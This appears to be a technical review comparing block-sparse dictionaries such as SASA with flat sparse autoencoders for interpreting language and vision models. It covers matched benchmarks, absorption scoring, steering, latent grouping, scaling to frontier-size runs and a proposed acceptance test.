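There is only weak evidence that SASA needs fewer training tokens than an ordinary SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with published SAEs that had twice as many columns and twice as many training tokens. On Mistral-7B, SASA scored 95.1% on next-token prediction after 500 million tokens, against 94.1% for an SAE trained on a billion. On GPT-2, it scored 97.1% after 150 million tokens, against 98.0% for an SAE trained on 300 million. But the published SAEs use an older design with a rectifier and an $\ell_1$ penalty,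 so the Mistral-7B result could come from the gate or the training recipe instead of the subspaces. In the better-controlled GPT-2 comparison, every dictionary was trained on the same 300 million tokens, which removes the confound but doesn't test sample efficiency. Testing that would require training block and flat dictionaries of equal size on, say, 30, 100 and 300 million tokens, with the same gate and optimiser.

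## Testing a trained block dictionary against a flat one

Experimenters can match the sizes of a block dictionary and a flat SAE in at least four ways: by the number of columns, active numbers per token, active units (blocks or single latents), or bits in the code. These choices favour different designs, so a claim that one beats the other means little unless we know which quantity was matched.

### What to hold equal

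In Dalili and Mahdavi's sweep over small GPT-2 dictionaries, the best-performing dictionary changes across the sweep. The entries below are next-token scores. Every dictionary has 12,288 columns, and each block dictionary activates 30 blocks per token.

| Directions per block | Active numbers | Block dictionary | TopK SAE, 30 active latents | TopK SAE, same active numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
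| 2 | 60 | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 120 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 240 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

The flat SAE does better in every row when the dictionaries use the same number of active numbers. When they use the same number of active units, blocks of eight do better than the flat SAE, blocks of four do about as well, and blocks of two do worse even though they use twice as many numbers as the flat SAE.

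It is unclear whether the block dictionary or the flat one gives the shorter code at similar scores. A dictionary with blocks of eight and 240 active numbers scores 99.3%, and a TopK SAE with 60 active latents scores 99.2%. Naming 30 blocks out of 1,536 takes about 210 bits, and naming 60 latents out of 12,288 takes about 540. But the block code contains 180 more numbers, so it is shorter only if those numbers average less than about 1.9 bits each. Dalili and Mahdavi do not report the code variances needed to check this.

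The main comparisons on real models hold different things equal:

| Comparison | Columns | Active numbers | Active units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, GPT-2 | equal | equal | 20 blocks against 120 latents |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, Mistral-7B | 32,768 against 65,536 | 80 against 285 | 10 blocks against 285 latents |
| Fel and colleagues, DINOv3 | b times as many for blocks | b times as many for blocks | equal |

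The synthetic tests differ again. Fel and colleagues report each method at its best setting, while Jerpelea and Ananthram matched the number of parameters.

### SASA's matched benchmark on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 experiment is the most carefully matched of these comparisons. They trained SASA and three kinds of flat SAE on layer 7 activations, giving each 24,576 columns, a target of 120 active numbers per token and 300 million tokens of web text.

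They scored absorption on first letters and, by the same procedure, on the ten concept families. For first letters, a linear probe finds the direction in activation space that indicates a word starts with, say, S. Further probes pick the few coordinates of the code that best detect the letter, called its main latents. Mean absorption is the share of the letter's signal that other coordinates supply when the main latents fall short. Full absorption is how often all the main latents are inactive while another coordinate supplies at least 40% of the signal.

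In the earlier member prediction test, the classifier had to name the particular weekday or colour using either one block of size six or up to six flat latents. For automated interpretability, a language model writes an explanation of a unit from examples and uses it to predict which unseen passages activate the unit. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
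| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token score | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 21.7 ± 3.0% | 25.3 ± 2.3% | 37.5 ± 3.5% | 11.3 ± 0.9% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 22.8 ± 2.1% | 21.4 ± 2.1% | 35.0 ± 5.0% | 8.7 ± 0.6% |
| Family absorption, mean | 52.7 ± 18.0% | 55.2 ± 1.4% | 46.4 ± 3.6% | 23.9 ± 4.4% |
| Family absorption, full | 25.0 ± 14.4% | 29.6 ± 8.7% | 25.2 ± 3.1% | 10.9 ± 4.0% |
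| Member prediction | below 68.9% | 68.9 ± 1.8% | below 68.9% | 86.2 ± 0.5% |
| Automated interpretability | 86.3 ± 0.2% | 87.7 ± 0.4% | 88.4 ± 0.2% | 83.2 ± 0.5% |

SASA has about half the absorption of the best flat SAE and identifies family members much more accurately. But its next-token score is 1.3 points below perfect, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 points for the flat SAEs, and its units are harder to explain.

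SASA and the flat SAEs were trained differently. SASA's inputs went through layer normalisation, which gives every activation the same mean and spread, and its learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 steps. The flat SAEs were trained on raw inputs without this warm-up. Either difference could have affected the scores, and Dalili and Mahdavi do not test them separately.

Across three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, SASA had the lowest mean first-letter absorption in only four of nine cases. For example, with 49,152 columns and 120 active numbers, TopK scored 13.2% and SASA 16.6%. SASA had the lowest full first-letter absorption in eight cases and the lowest mean family absorption in all nine, although the family scores were nearly equal with the largest dictionary and the most active numbers (58.1% against 58.6% for TopK).

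More active blocks made SASA's family absorption much worse. With 24,576 columns it rose from 5.5% at 60 active numbers to 45.7% at 240. This matters because SASA needs more active numbers than a flat SAE to reconstruct equally well. In the 12,288-column sweep, SASA with 240 active numbers has about the same next-token score as flat SAEs with 60:

| Measure | SASA, 240 active | TopK, 60 active | BatchTopK, 60 active | Matryoshka, 60 active |
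| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token score | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 14.8% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 15.3% |
| Family absorption, mean | 36.6% | 43.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| Member prediction, up to 6 columns | 68.0% | 66.1% | 56.0% | 59.9% |
| Member prediction, up to 24 columns | 87.6% | 67.8% | 60.0% | 76.9% |

Most of SASA's advantage disappears in this comparison. Its lead over TopK in family absorption is smaller than the 8-to-10-point variation between seeds, and its lead in member prediction with six columns is two points. Only the 24-column test still clearly favours it. The headline results therefore show what blocks achieve with worse reconstruction, and the case for using them is weaker for someone who needs a fixed level of reconstruction.

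### Scoring blocks and scoring coordinates

The first-letter benchmark treats each of SASA's 24,576 coordinates as a separate unit, while the family benchmark treats each block as one unit, so the two can give conflicting results for the same dictionary.

Suppose a block of two represents "starts with S" along a line halfway between its two columns. Each coordinate supplies half of the letter's signal, and both are active on the same words, so adding the second to a probe that already uses the first helps little. The benchmark may therefore list only the first as a main latent and count the second as having absorbed half the feature. Rotating the block's basis by 45 degrees would remove this absorption without changing any reconstruction. Scoring single coordinates can therefore show absorption that doesn't appear when the block is read as a whole.

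Full absorption has the opposite problem, because it requires the main latents to be almost exactly zero (below $10^{-8}$). A flat latent is exactly zero whenever the gate does not select it. A block's coordinates are signed and switch on together, so a coordinate irrelevant to the current word is still nonzero whenever its block is active. A block that holds several features is on whenever any of them is present, so its coordinates rarely fall below the threshold. This may explain SASA's family scores at 240 active numbers, where mean absorption was 45.7% but full absorption only 0.8%. The main blocks were nearly always on, but other blocks supplied much of the signal.

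Scoring whole blocks avoids the dependence on the basis but cannot detect unrelated features inside a block. A block containing both weekdays and colours could score well on both families. A fair comparison would also score sets of six latents from the flat dictionary as single units, since six latents can cover a family more easily than one can.

The automated interpretability test uses only the norm of a block's contribution, so it measures whether one description fits every time the block fires and ignores the position inside the block. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that combining related values in one block makes a single description harder to write. However, SASA has a sixth as many units to describe, and they fire as often as the flat latents, on about 0.49% of tokens on average.

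Member prediction has a less obvious bias. Before choosing units for the classifier, Dalili and Mahdavi discard any that fire on fewer than half of the family's examples. A flat latent for Tuesday fires on roughly a seventh of weekday names, so the rule excludes it and every other latent that represents a single day, even though seven such latents together would identify the day almost perfectly. The sweep suggests that this rule affects the results. With 12,288 columns and 30 active numbers, raising the budget from six columns to 24 left the scores of all three flat SAEs unchanged, between 48.5% and 52.7%, probably because so few latents qualified. The test therefore compares how much a general weekday unit reveals about the day, not how much information about weekdays each dictionary contains.

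### Absorption and steering in Mistral-7B

On Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found mean first-letter absorption of 66.1% for a published flat SAE and 25.9% for SASA, with full absorption of 17.0% and 4.4%. The two dictionaries differ in columns, active numbers, training tokens and gate, so the comparison cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the blocks. In the flat GPT-2 dictionaries, absorption usually rose with the number of active latents, and the published Mistral SAE has 285 active latents against SASA's 80 active numbers. An earlier version of the paper gave 24.0% for the published SAE and 18.3% for SASA. The published SAE is the same in both versions, so the scoring must have changed, and the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly.

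The steering results are stronger evidence that the model uses what a block represents. Removing the subspace of the best month or weekday block roughly halved the probability of a matching word, while removing the second-best block for the same concept barely changed it (86.1% to 85.9% for months, 90.0% to 88.1% for weekdays).

Dalili and Mahdavi also tried the reverse. They took prompts in which a sentence appears twice and the second copy stops just before the month or weekday, and they replaced the name in the first copy with an unrelated noun such as "lamp". At the noun's position they added a vector, the block's average contribution over all the month names or over all the weekday names. At twice the vector's normal strength, the probability of a month name rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, and that of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1%. At that strength, vectors of the same length from other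 blocks or in random directions never gave a probability above 11.3%. In sentences written for months, the weekday vector raised the probability of a weekday name from 0.1% to 43.4%.

This experiment had no flat baseline, and a flat latent that fires on every month name might steer equally well, because averaging over all the names cancels a ring centred on the origin and leaves only the single direction they share. A test of the subspace itself would move the block's code from one month's position to another's and check whether the model's prediction changed to match.

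### Evidence from vision models

Fel and colleagues tested how well DINOv3 blocks detect the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each class and block, they fitted a direction inside the block by logistic regression, took the highest projection over an image's 196 patches and chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed images against false alarms. They kept the best block for each class. Blocks detected classes better than single directions at every number of active units, and the gap grew with block size.

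The comparison favours blocks because a dictionary with 32,768 blocks of four has four times as many columns as its flat counterpart, and because the fitted direction gives each block extra parameters that a flat latent lacks. A fairer baseline would fit a classifier on four flat latents. Maps of where a block fires were also about five times smoother across the image for blocks of four than for single directions, but this result has the same problem, since pooling any four related latents would also smooth a map.

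The InceptionV1 curve block is a cleaner case because researchers already knew the feature. Individual neurons and flat SAE latents each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, while the block responded to all orientations. The block's output also had extra loops, which circle two and three times per full turn. The noise control described earlier rules out the featurizer as their source. Since the block was active at every orientation, it acted as a linear map, which cannot create extra loops. The second and third loops also held larger shares of variance in the network's own response (25.9% and 16.8%) than in the block's output (18.3% and 12.0%).

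The control does not distinguish one curved feature from many single directions. If we space identical detectors evenly around the circle, their joint response also contains loops that circle two, three or more times, and these extra loops are stronger when the detectors are narrower. The block and the set of narrow detectors may be two descriptions of the same activity. The block's description is more compact and shows how the orientations relate to each other.

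### Grouping the latents of a flat dictionary

The strongest alternative to a block dictionary is a flat SAE with its latents grouped after training. Engels and colleagues found the circular features this way in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by clustering the latents of flat SAEs and looking for clusters whose joint contributions formed interesting shapes. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, the GPT-2 clusters had 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. SASA represents all three, along with seasons, in one block of six columns. That is more compact than 35 latents, but the clusters separated days, months and years.

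Grouping latents after training works on SAEs that already exist and allows groups of any size, while the block dictionaries that people have trained successfully use one size throughout. It also needs little compute when it compares decoder directions. For 24,576 latents, computing the cosines between all pairs of decoder directions takes as many operations as encoding 24,576 tokens.

Deciding which of the flat SAE's latents belong together is difficult. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the latents of a published Mistral SAE by linking any two whose directions have a cosine of at least 0.5. If an SAE represents the weekday ring with seven latents, one per day, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so this rule links all seven into one group. If it uses only four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, every cosine is 0 or −1 and the rule links none of them. Cosine clustering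 therefore finds features that the flat SAE splits among many latents but misses those it represents with few.

Grouping latents that fire together has the opposite weakness. It can link the latents on two perpendicular axes, since most points on the ring need both, but it may miss seven single-day latents because they may never fire on the same token. According to Fel and colleagues, Goodfire's earlier work regrouped latents with an Ising model, a statistical model with one coupling for each pair of on/off variables. A dictionary with 24,576 latents has about 300 million pairs.

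Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs tend to spread a feature over many partly redundant latents. Dalili and Mahdavi contrast this with the compact representation that an idealised decoder could achieve. The more latents a feature is spread over, the easier it is for a grouping method to miss some. But the typical group may not be badly fragmented. When Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the latents of two published SAEs, the median cluster had 2.18 latents per dimension on GPT-2 and 1.67 on Mistral-7B. Latents that cannot go negative need about two per dimension to cover a subspace along its axes, so ratios near two don't indicate waste.

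Blocks have been compared directly with a grouped flat SAE only on synthetic data. In the tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram described earlier, grouping by firing statistics closed more than half of the gap between the flat SAE and the blocks, but less of it when unrelated features occurred together. They did not group by cosine. On real activations, neither Dalili and Mahdavi nor Fel and colleagues compare their blocks with a grouped flat SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi use clusters to measure redundancy, but do not include them in the absorption or member-prediction benchmarks. A grouped flat SAE is the most important missing baseline because it might keep the flat SAE's better next-token score and gain much of the advantage of scoring several columns together.

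### Correlated features in one block

A block that beats every baseline may still hold several one-dimensional features that are related in meaning or tend to occur together, rather than one multi-dimensional feature, as Engels warned after the 2024 group SAE experiments. The training objective encourages this, because putting two features that often appear on the same tokens in one block frees a place among the s active blocks. SASA's rank penalty doesn't discourage it, since the penalty for a direction is about the same whichever block it is in.

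Some of SASA's examples fit this account. One GPT-2 block responds to sports vocabulary, and its code separates into three clusters for sports, championships and awards. Dalili and Mahdavi present this as geometric structure inside a feature, but three related topics that share a block would produce the same clusters.

Engels and colleagues proposed a statistical test. They call a feature irreducible if it cannot be divided into lower-dimensional parts that vary independently or never occur together. Two unrelated topics in one block fail this test. A ring passes because, whichever axes we choose, a point's position along one axis narrows its position along the other to two possibilities. The number of dimensions also helps distinguish a ring from unrelated features, since seven unrelated weekday features with nearly perpendicular directions would span about seven dimensions, while a ring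 spans two.

Plots of rings need careful interpretation, however. To draw the calendar circle for the GPT-2 block, Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a linear projection that moves the twelve average month codes towards evenly spaced points on a circle in calendar order. The same fit on twelve random points in six dimensions would match about 55% (6/11) of the variance of the targets. A better check would fit the projection on nine months and predict the positions of the other three, because unrelated features that happen to share a block would not help predict them.

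One causal test is to change an activation's position inside the block and measure how the model's output changes. Moving an activation around the circle in Mistral-7B changes the probabilities of particular days or months, which is hard to explain if the block only marks that some calendar word is present. This result does not rule out separate features for each day, since a large enough move along the circle also takes the activation from one day's direction to another's. Testing intermediate points and held-out positions would better distinguish a continuous circle from separate day features.

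The distinction matters if the block is supposed to reveal a variable that the model computes with, such as the angle of a curve or the day of the week. Someone who only wants a shorter list of units to inspect may be happy with a block that collects related topics.

### An acceptance test

The following test fits a dictionary small enough to train several times.

1. Train flat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same columns, tokens, input scaling, warm-up and optimiser as the block dictionary, with at least three training seeds for each. Include one flat run with equal active numbers and one with fewer, chosen to match the block dictionary's next-token score.
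2. Group each flat SAE's latents into sets of at most b, once by cosine and once by firing statistics. Add a control that groups them at random. Score these sets exactly as you score blocks.
3. Measure next-token score, description length, whole-unit absorption and member prediction. Drop the rule that excludes latents firing on fewer than half of a family's examples, and choose the latents that together predict the member best.
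4. For features with a known order, such as months, predict the code of held-out members from the others. Then move the code from one member to another and check that the model's output follows, using the grouped flat latents as a baseline.

Any of these results should count as failure:

- A flat SAE with the same next-token score has a shorter code and matches the blocks on the other measures.
- Grouped flat latents come within the variation between seeds on absorption and member prediction. Clustering an existing SAE would then do the job without a new training run.
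- Randomly grouped latents achieve most of the improvement, which would mean that it comes from scoring several columns as one unit.
- The codes of ordered features form separate clusters, and the held-out members are no easier to predict than chance. The dictionary may still be a useful index of related topics, but it has not recovered multi-dimensional features.

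## Published runs and the distance to frontier-model scale

The widest published block-sparse dictionary has 131,072 columns. In 2024, OpenAI trained a flat SAE with 16 million latents, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million. The gap matters because a small dictionary has room only for a model's more common features, and because some training failures appear only at large sizes.

### Block, mixture and manifold runs

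The table covers runs whose units have several dimensions. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Model (d) | Blocks | Block size | Columns | Training tokens | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SASA, main run | GPT-2 Small (768) | 4,096 | 6 | 24,576 | 300 million | one A100 |
| SASA, widest run | GPT-2 Small (768) | 8,192 | 6 | 49,152 | 300 million | one A100 |
| SASA | Mistral-7B (4,096) | 4,096 | 8 | 32,768 | 500 million | one A100 |
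| Goodfire featurizers, widest runs | DINOv3 (768) | 4,096 to 32,768 | 32 to 4 | 131,072 | three passes over stored activations | – |
| Goodfire featurizer | SDXL | – | 16 | – | – | – |
| Block featurizers, August 2026 | DINOv3 and CLIP | 16,384 | 3 | 49,152 | – | – |
| Block crosscoder, August 2026 | DINOv3 and CLIP together | 8,192 | – | – | – | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | 32,000 regions | 10 and a centre | 352,000 | 100 million | – |
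| SMixAE | language models | – | – | – | – | – |

The DINOv3 sweep by Fel and colleagues allowed up to 160,000 columns, but the widest combinations on their grid, such as 32,768 blocks of four, have 131,072 columns. Jerpelea and Ananthram describe their best dictionaries as 16,384-dimensional with blocks of three. Since 16,384 is not a multiple of three, it is probably the number of blocks.

The mixture of factor analyzers has the most columns, but it belongs in a different comparison because it does not add features together.

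A short search of arXiv preprints up to December 2026 found no wider block-sparse dictionary. The search did not cover blogs or news, and laboratories may have larger unpublished runs.

Anthropic's MOLTs come closest to an exception. A MOLT with as many parameters as Lindsey and colleagues' largest transcoder would have about 120,000 transforms with a combined rank of 10 million. Even the smallest MOLTs, with 1/32 of the parameters, have a combined rank of about 310,000, more than twice the number of columns in the widest block dictionary. But MOLTs replace MLP layers instead of decomposing activations, and Lindsey and colleagues intend them to work alongside SAEs.

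### The flat runs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the OpenAI run in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained the autoencoder on the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The last column of the table gives each latent count divided by 131,072, the number of columns in the widest block dictionary.

| Flat run | Latents | Live latents | Training tokens | Ratio |
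| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million | 93% | 40 billion | 122 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million | about 35% | – | 259 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder | about 10 million | – | – | 76 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B attention outputs (2025) | 1 million | over 99% | – | 8 |

Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's SAE were alive. If we count only live latents, the two largest runs are 114 and 92 times as wide as the widest block dictionary. The gap is larger for language models, where the widest SASA run has 49,152 columns and OpenAI's SAE is more than 300 times as wide.

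The open SAE collections that outside researchers use are much closer in size to the block dictionaries. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses dictionaries with between 10,000 and 100,000 features from Google's Gemma Scope 2 and similar suites for Qwen and Llama, though the suites may include wider ones. The block dictionaries are therefore an ordinary size for academic work and small only compared with the laboratories' largest runs.

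The runs also differ less in training tokens than in width. SASA's Mistral-7B run used about 15,000 tokens per column, and OpenAI's run used 2,500 per latent. A wider block dictionary might not need proportionally more tokens, since Gao and colleagues found that the tokens a flat SAE needs to converge on GPT-4 grow roughly as the 0.65th power of its width. By that rule, a dictionary 128 times as wide as SASA's would need about 12 billion tokens instead of 64 billion. Gao and colleagues point out that this growth rate cannot continue forever, because the training signal for each latent would eventually vanish.

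A hundredfold increase in width buys a moderate improvement in reconstruction. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, as a fraction of the variance, with the formula

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k),$$

where n is the number of latents and k the number active. With k = 128, widening the SAE from 131,072 latents to 16 million lowers the error from 0.34 to 0.23, if the fit holds that far. The second term, which does not depend on n, accounts for 0.18 of both figures. Most of the other measures that Gao and colleagues tried also improved with width, including how well single latents detect 61 labelled properties of text.

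The distance to a frontier model is greater than these ratios suggest. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error, and GPT-4, released in 2023, is no longer a frontier model.

### Why the block runs stayed small

University groups stopped at tens of thousands of columns because they had limited compute, but that doesn't explain why industry laboratories didn't go further. A block dictionary takes about as much computation per column as a flat SAE, so the compute OpenAI used for its run would have been enough to train roughly 2.7 million blocks of six columns.

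Timing probably explains more. The block dictionaries in the table all date from 2026. A laboratory choosing what to scale in 2024 would have found little published support for blocks, and the group SAEs that Engels and colleagues tried that summer gave discouraging results. Flat SAEs already had encouraging results on language models from 2023.

Dead blocks do not seem to be the obstacle at the sizes tried so far. Jerpelea and Ananthram's crosscoder had one dead block out of 8,192. This is weak evidence about a million blocks, since up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' flat SAEs without measures to prevent it.

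Splitting is the better-documented problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram removed or inserted blocks in DINOv3 and CLIP to test their effects. They found most features spread over several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few at once. On synthetic data, they followed 83 pairs of blocks that ended up sharing a feature. Both blocks in a pair settled on the feature around the third pass over the data, and their subspaces grew similar for a while. The subspaces then moved apart until nearly perpendicular, with each block holding a different part of the feature.

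Their proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes the gate so that it goes through each sample's blocks from the largest norm down. It skips any block that overlaps by more than 0.1 with one it has already accepted, and credits the accepted block with a win. Two blocks that share a feature then have to take turns, which pushes each to learn the whole feature, so their overlap rises. Once the overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins keeps the feature permanently. The contests begin only after about 16 passes over the data, because many pairs that overlap early in training later settle on different features.

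On synthetic data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. A larger run would have to select blocks one after another on every token, which suits GPUs less well than a single ranking, and record wins for many pairs. This remedy for splitting is promising but still needs to be tested on a real model.

**Reconstruction.** In the SASA sweep with 12,288 columns and blocks of six, Dalili and Mahdavi found the following next-token scores:

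| Active numbers | SASA | TopK | Loss of score, SASA relative to TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 95.8% | 98.7% | 3.2 times |
| 60 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 3.4 times |
| 120 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 3.0 times |
| 240 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 3.5 times |

The gap between SASA and TopK shrinks in percentage points as more numbers are active, but SASA always loses about three times as much as TopK. This difference matters even though the scores are high. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2% on the same kind of scale, yet GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A laboratory that wants to explain most of a model's behaviour has a good reason to prefer the flat design, at least until someone shows that the difference disappears at larger sizes.

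**Benefits shrink with width.** SASA's clearest advantage is low absorption for concept families such as weekdays and colours. Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption at three widths. Each cell below gives SASA's mean absorption first and the best flat SAE's second.

| Columns | 60 active numbers | 120 active numbers | 240 active numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,288 | 5.5% / 43.4% | 25.5% / 49.7% | 36.6% / 59.1% |
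| 24,576 | 5.5% / 32.0% | 23.9% / 46.4% | 45.7% / 54.3% |
| 49,152 | 13.7% / 29.1% | 31.5% / 49.6% | 58.1% / 58.6% |

SASA's lead shrinks with each increase in width. With 60 active numbers it falls from 38 points to 26 and then 15, and with 240 active numbers it disappears. Results vary between seeds by several points, sometimes by more than ten, and the sweep covers only a fourfold change in width, so this is too little evidence to extrapolate to millions of columns. The decline is still relevant to deciding whether to pay for a large run. In the DINOv3 sweep, the reconstruction advantage of larger blocks also shrank as the dictionaries grew wider.

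Much of the software for flat SAEs assumes that a unit has one strength and one direction. This includes attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer cause features in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the standard version uses the source feature's decoder direction and the target feature's encoder direction to compute an edge. MOLT transforms have no fixed output direction, so their graphs needed a different method and were somewhat more unwieldy.

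For two blocks g and h, the edge is a b × b matrix $E_hJD_g$, where J is the linearised effect of the layers in between. With blocks of six this is 36 numbers, which change if either basis rotates. On a particular input, however, the matrix gives a single number that does not depend on the bases:

$$\frac{p_h^\top E_h J D_g z_g}{\|p_h\|},$$

the amount that block g adds to block h's response in the direction of that response. The mathematics is therefore manageable, and what is missing is the software and experience in reading the results.

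Crosscoders, which researchers use to compare two models through one shared code, were harder to adapt to blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that a single block would combine a feature found only in model A with an unrelated one found only in model B, because each model's decoder can use different coordinates of the block. A flat latent has only one coordinate, so it can't do this. Their fix reserves some blocks for each model. With 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 for each model, the crosscoder explained 71% of the variance for DINOv3 and 66% for CLIP. Missing tools are thus a real but solvable drawback of switching to blocks, and they would not stop anyone from training a large dictionary.

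**Interest in SAEs.** A laboratory that has moved on from SAEs has little reason to scale up a variant of them, but the published evidence of such a shift is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders shatter a model's computation into tiny pieces. They found features that each cover one specific sum, like entries in an addition lookup table, and they expect that capturing a whole model this way would take an astronomical number of features. They changed how they represent computation but kept SAEs for the activations. Work on flat dictionaries also continued, with Gemma Scope 2 in 2025 and both the Qwen suite and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* in 2026. Declining interest may have played a part, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

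### Whether blocks suit language

Fel and colleagues, who trained the widest block dictionaries, extend their doubt about language to video and cite work on the sequential structure of language. More generally, they expect hierarchical, temporal, overlapping or compositional features to need another kind of unit.

Sequence plausibly matters because a block gate treats each token separately and activates the same number of blocks on every token. In a contract, "this is legal text" stays true for thousands of tokens, while "this word is a weekday" is true for one, and the model behind block sparsity can't represent that difference. A TopK SAE has the same limitation, so this objection supports designs that use neighbouring tokens but gives no reason to prefer flat dictionaries over blocks.

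SASA's results on months and weekdays in Mistral-7B count against a strong version of the doubt. Dalili and Mahdavi also examined raw GPT-2 activations before training any dictionary on them. Of the 768 principal components, 14 captured 90% of the variance on prompts about dates and times, and 33 did on prompts about places. They grouped 120,000 activations from ordinary web text into 256 clusters and kept 16 principal directions for each. Reconstructing new activations from up to 16 of these local subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the best single set of 256 directions for all the text.

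That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Sixteen subspaces of 16 directions also give up to 256 directions, but the method chooses them separately for each activation from 4,096. This choice helps whether or not features have several dimensions, and a flat dictionary has even more freedom to choose. The calendar results are more convincing, but Dalili and Mahdavi chose those concepts partly because earlier work had found circles there.

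Some language features fit blocks well, but it is unclear whether they are typical. The DINOv3 experiments resolved this question for images by measuring how many dimensions the average block uses. Making the same measurement on a language model, with blocks of several sizes, would be more informative than finding more examples like months and weekdays.

### How manifolds could use up a flat dictionary

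*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, Goodfire, 2025) gives the best theoretical reason to expect blocks to matter more at scale. As Dalili and Mahdavi summarise it, a flat SAE may assign many latents to a single manifold and so learn far fewer distinct features than its width suggests.

A simple model shows when this would happen. Rank the features by importance, and let the i-th have weight $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which combines how often it occurs with how large it is. Suppose that n latents on a feature leave an error of $p_i n^{-\beta}$. If training places each new latent where it reduces the error most, the benefit of one more latent ends up equal for every feature. The i-th feature then has

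$$n_i = \Big(\frac{D}{i}\Big)^{\gamma} \text{ latents}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta},$$

where D is the number of features that get at least one. Adding these up gives the total number of latents N:

$$N \approx \frac{D}{1-\gamma} \;\text{ if } \gamma < 1, \qquad N \approx \zeta(\gamma)\,D^{\gamma} \;\text{ if } \gamma > 1,$$

where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, a constant for a given $\gamma$.

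If $\gamma$ is below 1, the number of distinct features still grows in proportion to the number of latents, despite the manifolds. If $\gamma$ is above 1 (that is, $\beta < \alpha$), most new latents go to features the dictionary already has. The earlier covering argument gives $\beta$. If only one latent can fire on an $r$-dimensional feature, the squared error falls as $n^{-2/(r-1)}$, so $\beta$ is 2 for a ring and 0.5 for a five-dimensional feature.

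If $\alpha = 1$ and features are five-dimensional, then $\gamma = 4/3$, and an SAE with 16 million latents would learn only about 100,000 distinct features. The most important feature would use more than a quarter of the latents, and ten times as many latents would yield only 5.6 times as many features. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the features are rings, then $\gamma = 0.5$, and the same SAE would learn 8 million features.

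A block large enough to hold a whole feature doesn't need more columns to lower the error, so the number of features grows in proportion to G. In the first example, 100,000 blocks of five, or 500,000 columns, would replace 16 million latents. The widest block dictionary, with 131,072 columns, could hold about 26,000 such features, so a hundredfold gap in columns would be about a fourfold gap in features. In the second example, blocks of two would need the same 16 million columns as the flat SAE, and blocks of six would need 48 million. Whether blocks save anything at scale depends on which example is closer to the truth.

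Imperfect blocks might still keep the advantage. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that a split feature almost always occupied exactly two blocks, which would double the number of columns without changing how that number grows. The advantage would shrink if blocks were too small. When only one block of size b may fire on an r-dimensional feature, $\beta$ is $2/(r-b)$, so the same crowding can return for features much wider than the blocks.

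Three things make the bad case less likely than the arithmetic implies. Word frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, which corresponds to $\alpha$ near zero, and if features behaved the same way, $\gamma$ would stay below 1. A flat SAE with enough active latents can also represent a feature with a basis instead of covering it slice by slice. Finally, someone would probably have noticed if a quarter of a large SAE's latents belonged to one feature.

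Evidence from trained SAEs does not settle the question. The loss floor that Gao and colleagues found could come from structure that flat latents capture badly, and they mention other kinds of structure as a possibility, but noise would also produce a floor. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found features spread over redundant latents but did not show that the spread grows with width. Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters with a modest median of about two latents per dimension, but the model predicts crowding on a few important features, which a median would not show. SASA's width sweep points the other way, since its lead in absorption shrank as the dictionaries grew.

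### A scaling study

Training flat and block dictionaries side by side over a wide enough range of sizes could distinguish the two trends. The following design uses layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where a SASA run already exists for comparison. Every dictionary has 64 active numbers per token, so dictionaries with block sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 64, 32, 16 and 8 active blocks per token.

| Columns | G for b = 1 | G for b = 2 | G for b = 4 | G for b = 8 | Training tokens |
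| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,768 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 0.5 billion |
| 131,072 | 131,072 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 1.2 billion |
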